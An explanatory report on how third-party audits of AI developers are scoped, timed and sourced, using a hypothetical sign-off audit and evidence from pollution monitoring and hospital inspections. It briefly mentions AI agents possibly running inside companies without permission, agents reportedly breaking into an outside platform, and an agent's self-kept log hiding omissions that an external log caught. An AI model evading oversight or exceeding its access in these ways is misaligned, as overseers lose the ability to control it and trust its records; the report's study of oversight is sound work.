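# Advance notice and the choice of records in third-party audits of AI developers

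## What is a third-party audit of an AI developer, and what would make its finding valid?

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an outside body uses non-public information to examine the developer's claims, systems or practices. The developer is a company that trains AI models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The outside body may be a non-profit, a commercial firm or a government institute. Unlike product reviewers and most academic testers, auditors can see internal documents, logs or unreleased versions of a model, or question staff.

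Customers, insurers, investors and legislators need a third-party audit because they cannot check a developer's safety work themselves. They mostly have the developer's own account, and the developer has a financial interest in how that account reads. Publishing everything would not solve the problem, because some details would help attackers or competitors and others take an expert to interpret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors examine developers while governments set minimum standards of competence and independence, supervise the auditors and act against negligent ones. Financial auditing divides the work in roughly the same way. Four parties therefore have a stake in an audit: the developer, which holds the evidence; the auditor, who sees part of it; the regulator, who sets the terms and may act on the result; and the public,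 which usually gets a summary and has to decide how much of it to believe.

Brundage and colleagues divide the auditor's work into verification and evaluation. Verification is checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power went into training a model. Evaluation is measuring or characterising a system or the company behind it. Either can be shallow or deep. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that nobody can properly interpret an audit's result without knowing what access the auditor had.

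### Systems and organisations

In an audit of a system, the auditor tests a model and its safeguards. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published such a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, calling it an evaluation. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of the model, a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, and the raw chain of thought (the working text a model produces before it answers). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication.

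An audit of an organisation examines its policies, its incidents and who made which decisions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI within the company. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission, which depends on a company's monitoring as much as on any model. The assessment covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn partway through without the public learning of it.

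Brundage and colleagues want the organisation to be the main unit of audit. A developer runs many models and versions at once, and a clean result for the flagship product is little evidence about an internal tool with wider permissions. Evidence about an organisation is harder to get, because a past decision to release a model can't be rerun the way a test can, so the auditor has to work from records and from what staff remember. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats interviews, process walkthroughs and incident records as the only evidence that can reveal a gap between a documented process and what people really do.

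### From the part examined to the whole

Audit validity is the degree to which an audit's finding matches the developer's actual safety or compliance over the whole period and all the systems that the finding covers. The auditor examines only some of the days, systems and records, so validity depends on how well that sample supports conclusions about the rest.

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) describes measurement as finding the amount of a concept in instances from a population. Its example is a conversational search engine. Suppose its makers want to know how often it stereotypes people in ordinary use, but they count cases in transcripts from testers who were trying to provoke it. Their estimate will be far too high, even if they count correctly, because the transcripts come from the wrong population.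 An audit that draws its records from the wrong population can likewise make a developer look better than it is.

Readers also tend to assume that a finding still describes the company on the day they read about it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate when the auditor reached it can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the models and the software around them.

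(The word "validity" has a second use in this field, for whether a test measures the thing that matters. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) this goes by the name of construct validity. A reviewer can complete a safety form without having thought about safety. That is a serious worry and a separate one, since even a perfect measure misleads when the auditor applies it to unrepresentative cases.)

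A claim must be specific enough to be shown false before anyone can judge whether evidence about a part supports a conclusion about the whole. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) asks the parties to fix four things before the check begins: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records it needs and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to check, while "Every release between January and December had a completed safety sign-off" is much closer to something an auditor can check. The paper is about AI agents, but the same form suits claims about a company just as well.

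### One developer, three routes to 100%

A hypothetical AI developer's policy requires a safety reviewer to sign off every release before it goes live. The developer made 100 releases last year. All 40 updates to its main chatbot had a sign-off, but only 30 of the other 60 releases did. Those 60 were internal tools, versions for particular customers and urgent fixes. The true sign-off rate for the year was therefore 70%. An auditor examined the company and reported 100%, which was the rate for the chatbot updates alone.

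Preparation could produce that number. In September the auditor tells the developer that it will examine the releases made in November. The notice period, which runs from when the developer learns what the auditor will examine and when, until the examination starts, is about two months. Managers lend the review team two extra people, the reviewers follow up on every form, and all eight of November's releases go out with a sign-off. In December the two people return to their own jobs, and releases start going out without sign-offs again. The auditor's finding of eight sign-offs for eight releases is accurate for November, but in the other eleven months only 62 of 92 releases, about two in three, had one. Temporary preparation means changes like these, which a developer makes for the audit and drops after it.

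Now suppose the auditor gives no warning and asks for files on 20 releases from anywhere in the year. A compliance officer exports the list of releases from the company's sign-off tool, the auditor picks 20 from it at random, and all 20 have sign-offs. But a release gets into the tool only when somebody opens a sign-off form for it, and for 30 releases nobody did. The list contains only the other 70 releases, all of which have sign-offs, so reading all 70 files would not have revealed the 30 that were missing.

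The record population is the complete set of records about which the auditor draws a conclusion, in this case the records of all 100 releases. The sample is the part the auditor reads. A random draw tends to make a sample resemble the list it came from, but this doesn't help if the failures are missing from that list. The auditor therefore also needs a completeness check, a test of whether the list leaves anything out. One way to do this is to compare the list with a second one that somebody else keeps for another purpose. The servers that deploy the software have a log with 100 entries, 30 of which have no match in the sign-off tool. A random sample of 20 from all 100 would have contained about six of those 30.

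Zhao and colleagues describe a similar case, also invented. A firm hands over its AI agent's log of outgoing e-mail. The log has a valid digital signature and lists three external e-mails with attachments for the period, but the mail gateway, which a different team runs, recorded four. A signature can authenticate the entries in a log (integrity) without showing that nothing was left out (completeness), yet people offer signed logs as audit trails as though integrity implied completeness. They cite a preprint in which a chained, tamper-evident log that an agent's own software kept about itself flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

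A mismatch between two lists gives the auditor a reason to investigate, but it may not prove a breach. In the e-mail case, a person might have sent the fourth message from the agent's account. Likewise, some of the 30 unmatched releases may have been signed off on paper.

The last route is running out of time. The auditor has the full list of 100 releases and three weeks. The chatbot team keeps its files in good order, so the auditor starts there, reads 40 sign-offs and finds them all complete. Records for the other 60 releases are scattered across e-mail threads and team folders, each request takes days, and the engagement ends before the auditor can check them. The body of the report gives the result as 40 out of 40, but the summary gives it as 100%. Brundage and colleagues write that auditors easily drift, often without meaning to, towards what is most legible and away from what is most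 risky. Under the rule that Zhao and colleagues propose, the auditor would call the year "undecidable" and list the missing files.

Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the other two. An auditor who makes a surprise visit in June will still find 70 out of 70 if they rely on the sign-off tool. The full server log doesn't help an auditor who only looks at November. An auditor with unlimited time can read every file on an incomplete list and still miss the files that were left off it.

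The damage falls mostly on favourable findings. A single release without a sign-off refutes the claim that every release had one, and it does so no matter who picked it or how long the auditor spent. Zhao and colleagues make this asymmetry precise for agents: one authenticated exception is enough to contradict a claim about all of an agent's actions, while support needs evidence that would have exposed any violation, including one the company never logged. (Rates are another matter. An auditor who looked only at urgent fixes could overstate how often the developer skips sign-off, just as the provoked transcripts overstate stereotyping.)

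Wording the finding more narrowly is a modest remedy. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) includes a proposed duty to limit reliance on a claim to what its evidence warrants. The auditor in the example could always have accurately reported just what it found, whether that was a sign-off for all eight releases in November, all 20 releases it drew from the sign-off tool, or all 40 chatbot updates. But none of these findings would have told a customer or a regulator what they wanted to know.

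Nobody in the example lied. The managers wanted a tidy month, the compliance officer exported the only list she had, and the auditor who ran out of time began with the files that were ready. Brundage and colleagues borrow from financial audit the distinction between error, an unintentional misstatement, and fraud, an intentional one. The example contains neither, because every document the developer handed over was accurate, and an auditor looking for false statements would have found none. Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much confidence an audit supports. Even at the second level, auditors assume that the areas they sampled are representative, and that assumption fails in the example. A developer acting in bad faith could use all three routes on purpose, and the resulting report might look exactly the same.

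### Measuring and improving

Suppose the two extra reviewers in the November example stay, and the sign-offs continue through December and all of the following year. That would be a lasting repair, which is a large part of what people hope audits will bring about. But the finding of 100% would still be wrong about the months before the auditor wrote.

Measuring how a developer behaves is a different aim from improving its behaviour. Two months' warning defeats the first aim, because the auditor can no longer find out what the developer does when left alone. But the warning may be the easiest way to get the sign-offs done, since the auditor only has to send a letter. An examination that ends in November can't show whether safety has improved for good, so the auditor would have to come back later to check.

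Casper and colleagues point out that developers who know what the tests are can change a model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Even if such a change is permanent, it is not a repair, because the model behaves better only on the cases the auditor tested.

Audits of AI developers tend to mix the two aims by design. Brundage and colleagues expect auditor and developer to collaborate, and they allow the developer to fix problems before the results come out. METR kept the aims apart in a May 2026 review. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low, and it gave METR non-public material to check the argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic was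 expected to revise the text, so METR (2026) produced two reviews, one of the report as it first arrived and one that took the coming changes into account, and recommended that readers use the first. Although the revised report may well be the better document, the first review is a better guide to the company's reasoning that outsiders never see, because it assesses what the company wrote before an outsider had commented on it.

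## How much warning, access and time are involved when outsiders examine AI developers today?

The auditor in the sign-off example could pick a month or ask for 20 files, and the developer agreed. In 2026, real evaluators have to negotiate for such things with the company they want to examine. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* resulted from such negotiations. Lawyers at Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR structure the pilot and negotiate the agreements behind it. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies as well as the public one. Each company had the right to drop out quietly, which put it in a strong position when negotiating what METR would see.

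### Who sets the date

The developer usually chooses when outsiders examine it. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, companies engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The companies decide which times those are.

Developers can choose their examiner as well as the date of a test, and they can also refuse a test. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. That same week, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI.

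When a test does go ahead, the evaluator gets short warning. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. The developer draws up the release plan, so it can give itself as much notice as it likes. The developer's advance notice may not matter much in a test of an unreleased model, because there is no everyday conduct yet to tidy up, though whether customers get the version tested is a separate question. Advance notice matters more when the evaluator is examining the company itself.

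In METR's biggest examination of a company so far this year, Anthropic invited METR to find out how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The examination ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. So Anthropic knew the subject before METR's staff began work.

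The warning probably did little harm in this case. METR was comparing recent progress with a period going back to March 2024, and a company can't improve two-year-old benchmark scores in a few weeks, though it could chase up missing sign-offs in that time. If METR had been checking whether staff routinely follow the safety rules, an invitation months ahead would have been a much bigger problem.

### Who sets the scope

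The same negotiations determine scope. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI believes developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins. This is reasonable, since evaluators need to know what to prepare for, but it also tells the developer what the evaluators won't examine. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to get only the minimum information necessary, with training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) protected. However, evaluators often can't tell what information is necessary until they have started examining the developer.

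Anthropic's current terms for METR, which *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October, are generous by comparison. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague, and will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

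These exclusions are easy to defend, but they limit what METR can find. Without customer data, it cannot check for itself how the models behaved when customers used them. Legal privilege protects exchanges with lawyers, and much of what a company writes about a serious incident may pass through its lawyers.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

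Developers have real reasons to limit access. The Frontier Model Forum points out that detailed information about safeguards could help someone bypass them, and that repeating a developer's tests in full takes time and computing power, may expose company techniques, and may need infrastructure that the company cannot share securely. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI also worry that evaluators working inside the company could carry its secrets to a rival. The precautions under discussion included barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, and having company employees watch them work. Being watched would largely undo the advantage of working inside the company, because the developer would learn what interested the evaluators as soon as they opened a file.

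The fear of leaks has some basis. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two attacks. Attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, and in May attackers probed its systems and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that no sensitive information got out, but it counted both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. In February, METR (2026) had already described six levels of confidentiality that limit who inside the organisation knows what. The separation goes further at Anthropic, where METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

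Better security would not fully solve the problem, though. One person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that what they regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. METR's question about Anthropic is an example, because an evaluator can't explain why a company's models are improving faster without looking at how it trains them, and its training methods are among its most valuable secrets.

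The effect of restricted access depends on what an evaluator wants to know. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits by training small neural networks to act as the auditor. They varied how much of a model's internal computations the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditing network was. Queries and network size mattered more than internal access for estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. Internal access was decisive when the auditor had to catch a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another. A developer could therefore make up for narrow access by allowing more queries in some audits, but not in those where the auditor doubts that the developer's evidence is honest. Both tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had trained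 themselves, and "access" meant access to a model's internals, so the results are only suggestive for an audit of logs and incident files. Goyal and colleagues say that others could extend their method to such records.

### Who supplies the records

METR based its analysis on internal data that Anthropic provided and on interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had shared codenames such as "Model 2" and that METR understood the models to have other names internally. Codenames are a sensible way to limit leaks, but an evaluator who has only codenames would find it harder to compare internal records with one another, which a completeness check requires.

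Records that a developer supplies can still lead to findings it doesn't want. METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which let it compare the public version with what it had seen. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

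Only the favourable part of METR's verdict, that the risk was low, depends on which records Anthropic selected. METR saw a great deal of material, and that finding may well be right.

Written questions give the evaluator more control over what it asks about, though the company still chooses what goes into the answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which dealt with the February risk report, drew partly on material from an earlier review. For that earlier review, Anthropic had supplied a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen of METR's questions about particular parts of the report, and a text that included five passages it had removed from the public version.

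METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, who can point to records that nobody thought to ask for or that somebody left out. Around the same time, CNBC (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. The company said they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but staff who think a conversation could get them fired will tell an evaluator less, even if they are wrong.

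### How long the evaluator has

SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio to test OpenAI's Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. At the long end of the range, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. However, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the project had the equivalent of only about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews.

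Time is arguably a form of access, since an evaluator with full permissions but only four days must leave most of the work undone. Charnock and colleagues' classification of access, which Goyal and colleagues cite, includes evaluation time frames alongside how much of a model and its training data an evaluator may see.

To examine something new, an evaluator has to write tasks, set up a safe place to run them and decide how to score the results. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that assessments designed by outsiders often need substantial time, particularly when they involve new techniques. An evaluator short of time will run the tests it already has, which are the ones the developer is most likely to know.

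Drawing out a model's full ability also takes time. A model that fails a task may succeed with different instructions, better tools or more attempts, and evaluators find the right combination largely by trial and error. If a model still does badly after two days, evaluators can't tell from the score whether it lacks the ability or they haven't yet found the right combination.

A short engagement can leave outside examiners no time to follow up an unexpected finding or reconsider their views. One question in METR's work at Anthropic was whether anything, such as a shortage of data or computing power, would slow the company's progress over the following 12 months. METR changed its mind about this several times during the assessment, so if the engagement had lasted only four days, it would have had to publish whatever view it held on the fourth. In the end, METR had seen no convincing evidence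 of an obstacle, but it said it was not confident in that conclusion.

Evaluators also need to run the same test repeatedly, because a language model can respond differently each time and small changes in wording can shift the result. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 100. An evaluator who does 50 runs has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of seeing it at least once, and needs around 300 runs to raise that chance to 95%. More computing power allows many runs at once, but someone still has to work out what happened in them.

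All of this tends to make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. The value of a clean result after four days depends on the evaluator. An evaluator that has tested a company's last five models with the same tasks can learn quite a lot about the sixth in that time, but one that is new to the company or is looking for a new kind of risk cannot.

Evaluators complain mostly about how little power they have. "We are currently not giving it enough time", Kasten told NPR, and he expects this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, said the work is rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power", and he wants legislation to set how extensive evaluations must be. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, described transparency in the field as quite poor overall, though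 he still counts evaluation results among the best evidence about the safety of these models. Reuters describes AI companies as pitching outside evaluators as a way to advance the technology safely without slowing it down. Developers badly want to keep that speed, and a month of testing before each release might reduce it.

An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer over a long period with standing access, seems to offer a way round this. The work no longer has to fit between a finished model and its release date, and the evaluator can follow up something strange over the following weeks or months. However, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that evaluators with this access also get as many documents as an employee does, and that a team of six which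 also has to design its own tests will spend most of its effort keeping up. He compares this with security audits of large systems, in which two auditors find real problems in the areas they reach and learn nothing about the rest. Krell works for a security vendor and none of the six has complained, but his point is hard to dismiss, because the auditor who started with the tidy chatbot files had the same problem on a smaller scale.

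### Who decides what the public reads

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the discussions. One person told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

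Both companies objected to parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, as well as what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

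These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a company can leave every conclusion unchanged and still use confidentiality claims to control how much of the evidence others can read.

In September Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, to test safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic pays for the work directly, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture is also a commercial partner of Anthropic, which announced in December 2025 that the two would invest together in a centre for designing new products based on its AI model, Claude. NPR found that the press releases about the evaluation work did not address the possible conflict of interest. In October Anthropic described its partnerships other than METR's, which would include Faculty's,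 as being at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has acknowledged that access to unreleased models and free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or not, that such privileged access "comes at a cost".

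Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that it considers a redaction excessive, without revealing what was redacted. OpenAI was further behind in October, when it said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks.

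A broader redaction rule applied to the report that METR published on 5 November from its eleven weeks of work, a project McCandlish described as separate from the embedded evaluators. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic left in the main conclusion, which was that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

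Redactions in 2025 were milder. Lucas Sato, answering a question on the forum LessWrong about METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, wrote that METR had redacted details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions. The comparison isn't quite fair to Anthropic, because METR was testing a model in 2025 and studying how a company builds its models in 2026, which involves far more secrets. But evaluators are now moving from testing models to studying how companies build them, so heavy redaction may become common.

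McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them as necessary for both commercial and safety reasons, since a precise account of what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. The safety argument is serious, because faster progress is what worries METR. It is also convenient for Anthropic, and only people who have seen the redacted passages can judge how many of them it applies to.

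The redactions make it harder for anyone else to find a mistake in METR's reasoning, though they do not make its estimate less accurate, because METR saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it from the report. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment more than it considered ideal. It noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued in September that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was getting ahead of the science. She wrote that AI companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that standards for such claims cannot develop if everyone has to rely on judgments they can't inspect.

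## Do organisations behave differently when they know an inspection is coming?

Months of warning probably did little harm to METR's study of Anthropic, but this is a guess, because no published study seems to have measured how notice changes what outsiders find at an AI developer. Such a study would require several developers to accept visits on randomly chosen dates, and at present developers mostly choose the dates themselves.

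In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that a predictable schedule gives a developer time to curate documents or influence how staff behave, and that evaluators who arrive unannounced can be more confident that they are seeing normal conditions. They expect surprise to add less when what is being assessed is hard to manipulate in advance. These arguments are plausible, but they have no measurements to support them. They also point out that unannounced inspection is standard practice in nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and British food hygiene. This shows that regulators believe surprise is useful, but it is little evidence of how much surprise reveals.

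Simulations don't settle the question either. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) tests simulated companies under five audit schedules, one of them partly random. One company, which lets its standards slip only between audits, did as well as an honest company on the benchmark's detection measures under all five schedules. But it is built to behave well during every audit, so the result doesn't show whether real companies can or would do the same.

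*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) mentions a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm being studied changed without notice. This is the closest real incident to a developer changing its system in response to an audit, but the algorithm may have changed for reasons unrelated to the researchers.

The evidence has to come from fields with a longer history of inspection than AI. Even there it is scarce, because measuring the effect of notice requires knowing what an organisation does when no inspector is present.

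### Air pollution on a published calendar

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found such a way by using satellites. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in the air and uses ground monitors to determine whether each county meets the limits. Counties that fail face tighter rules for their factories and can lose federal highway money. Running a monitor is expensive because someone has to collect the filters and send them to a laboratory, so the EPA lets many sites measure on only one day in six. It publishes the coming year's dates in advance.

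A NASA satellite passes over every day, whether or not the monitor below is running. Zou used its images to compare the air around 1,193 of these sites, in 563 counties, on monitored and unmonitored days between 2001 and 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days (standard error 0.4 points, 95% range roughly 0.8% to 2.4%), which is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was similar across the five unmonitored days and dipped on the sixth, when the monitors ran.

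It is hard to think of anything else that follows a six-day cycle, and Zou has a good check on the explanation. The EPA's calendar applies everywhere, so he could look at what happened on "monitoring days" at 490 sites after their monitors had closed down. While the monitors were running the gap was 2.1%, and after they closed it vanished. He also found no gap around more than 800 monitors that mostly follow the same calendar but measure pollutants with no legal limit. (He offers a third check, at sites that measure every day, where he found no significant gap. This one is weaker than it looks, because its margin of error is wide enough to hide a gap of 1.6%.)

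The gap varied a lot around the average. It exceeded 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, but there was no gap when they had been far below it. This matters when an inspection result is read as a pass or a fail, because a shift of 1.6% is harmless for a county far from the limit, but the shift seems to be largest for the counties where it could change the result.

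Zou observed part of this directly in the warnings that local governments issue on days of bad air. The warnings ask people to drive less and use less energy, and governments have some discretion over when to issue them. A new warning was about 10% more likely on a monitoring day. Zou estimates that the monitoring calendar influenced about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in his data, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. He did not observe factories cutting production on monitoring days, and has to infer it from where the gaps are largest.

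The main doubt is about what the satellite measures. It takes one picture at about 10:30 in the morning and measures particles in the whole column of air above a 10 km by 10 km square, whereas the EPA's limits apply to air near the ground, usually averaged over 24 hours. The two measures are strongly correlated, but the 1.6% figure does not estimate the error in the official readings.

At sites that measured one day in three, the gap was under 0.3%, which Zou could not distinguish from zero. He did, however, find some response at sites far from any daily monitor. A published calendar may be less of a problem when the inspector comes often.

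Organisations can exploit a monitoring system by choosing when to pollute or when to monitor. In a follow-up study, *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors for shutdowns at suspiciously convenient times, and found clusters of monitors with such shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

### Hospitals that did not know the date

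Zou's counties knew every date. The obvious remedy is to keep the date secret, and in Denmark researchers tested whether that reveals more problems.

In hospital accreditation, an outside body checks hospitals against a set of standards. In most countries inspectors fix the date 6 to 12 months ahead, and critics complain that hospitals then "put on a show". Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, invited all 30 Danish public hospitals to take part in a randomised trial, and 23 agreed. Each hospital received a date for a meeting between its managers and the inspectors, and assumed the inspection would take place over the two days before. The inspectors came on those days at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12.

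Pairs of inspectors, each a doctor and a nurse, rated the wards on 113 indicators, from management to patient safety. Hospitals that knew the date fully met the standard in 96.5% of ratings, compared with 96.0% for hospitals inspected by surprise. After adjustment, the surprised hospitals scored 0.6 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher). The researchers had expected surprise to double the failure rate from 5% to 10%, but the results ruled that out.

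The researchers could not rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. Only around 4% of ratings in each group were failures, so a gap of 2.5 percentage points would mean that surprise visits found some 70% more failures. Ratings from the same hospital were also far more alike than the researchers had assumed when they planned the trial, so the 16,202 ratings contain less information than the same number of independent ratings would.

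A more serious doubt is that the managers who knew the date had no formal reason to prepare for it. The hospitals had agreed to take part on the understanding that nobody would publish the results and that the results would not affect accreditation. Many Danish doctors already resented accreditation as paperwork, and Ehlers and colleagues concede that some managers may have done nothing to prepare, although they found no evidence of an agreement not to. In addition, the hospitals that were not told the date still knew that an inspection was due within a few months, and any early preparation on their part would have narrowed the gap between the two groups.

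The few other studies tend to favour inspections with little or no notice. Ehlers and colleagues cite an earlier Australian pilot, which suggested that more organisations would fall below the accreditation threshold if inspectors came at short notice, which can mean 48 hours, for example. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* reports that short-notice assessment became compulsory for every Australian hospital after another trial there in 2017. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on how to design third-party AI audits, cites a study of nursing homes in which unannounced inspections gave better information about the quality of care, while announced ones could be better suited to finding organisational problems.

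### After the inspectors arrive

Suppose the secret holds and the inspectors come as a complete surprise. From then on the staff know that they are there.

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, switched to unannounced visits in 2006. Its inspectors come every 18 to 36 months and stay for a week. Losing accreditation can badly hurt a hospital. AcademyHealth notes that employees know when a visit is under way and that many hospitals now train them in "survey readiness". Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017) quotes Anupam Jena, a physician and researcher at Harvard: "It's an enormous fire drill for hospitals when the inspectors arrive."

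Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, tested whether hospitals' reaction to an inspection made any difference to patients. At 1,984 hospitals inspected between 2008 and 2012, they compared Medicare patients (mostly people over 65) admitted during the week of the inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it. Hospitals did not know which week the inspectors would choose, so patients admitted that week should have been no healthier than the others, and the two groups were similar on the characteristics the researchers could check.

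The 30-day death rate was 7.03% for patients admitted during inspections and 7.21% for those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). That is about 290 fewer deaths (about 25 to 540) among the roughly 245,000 patients admitted in inspection weeks. The researchers also shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real dates produced a larger drop than 99.5% of the shuffles. In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted drop was 0.38 percentage points (0.03 to 0.74), or about 6% of the usual death rate.

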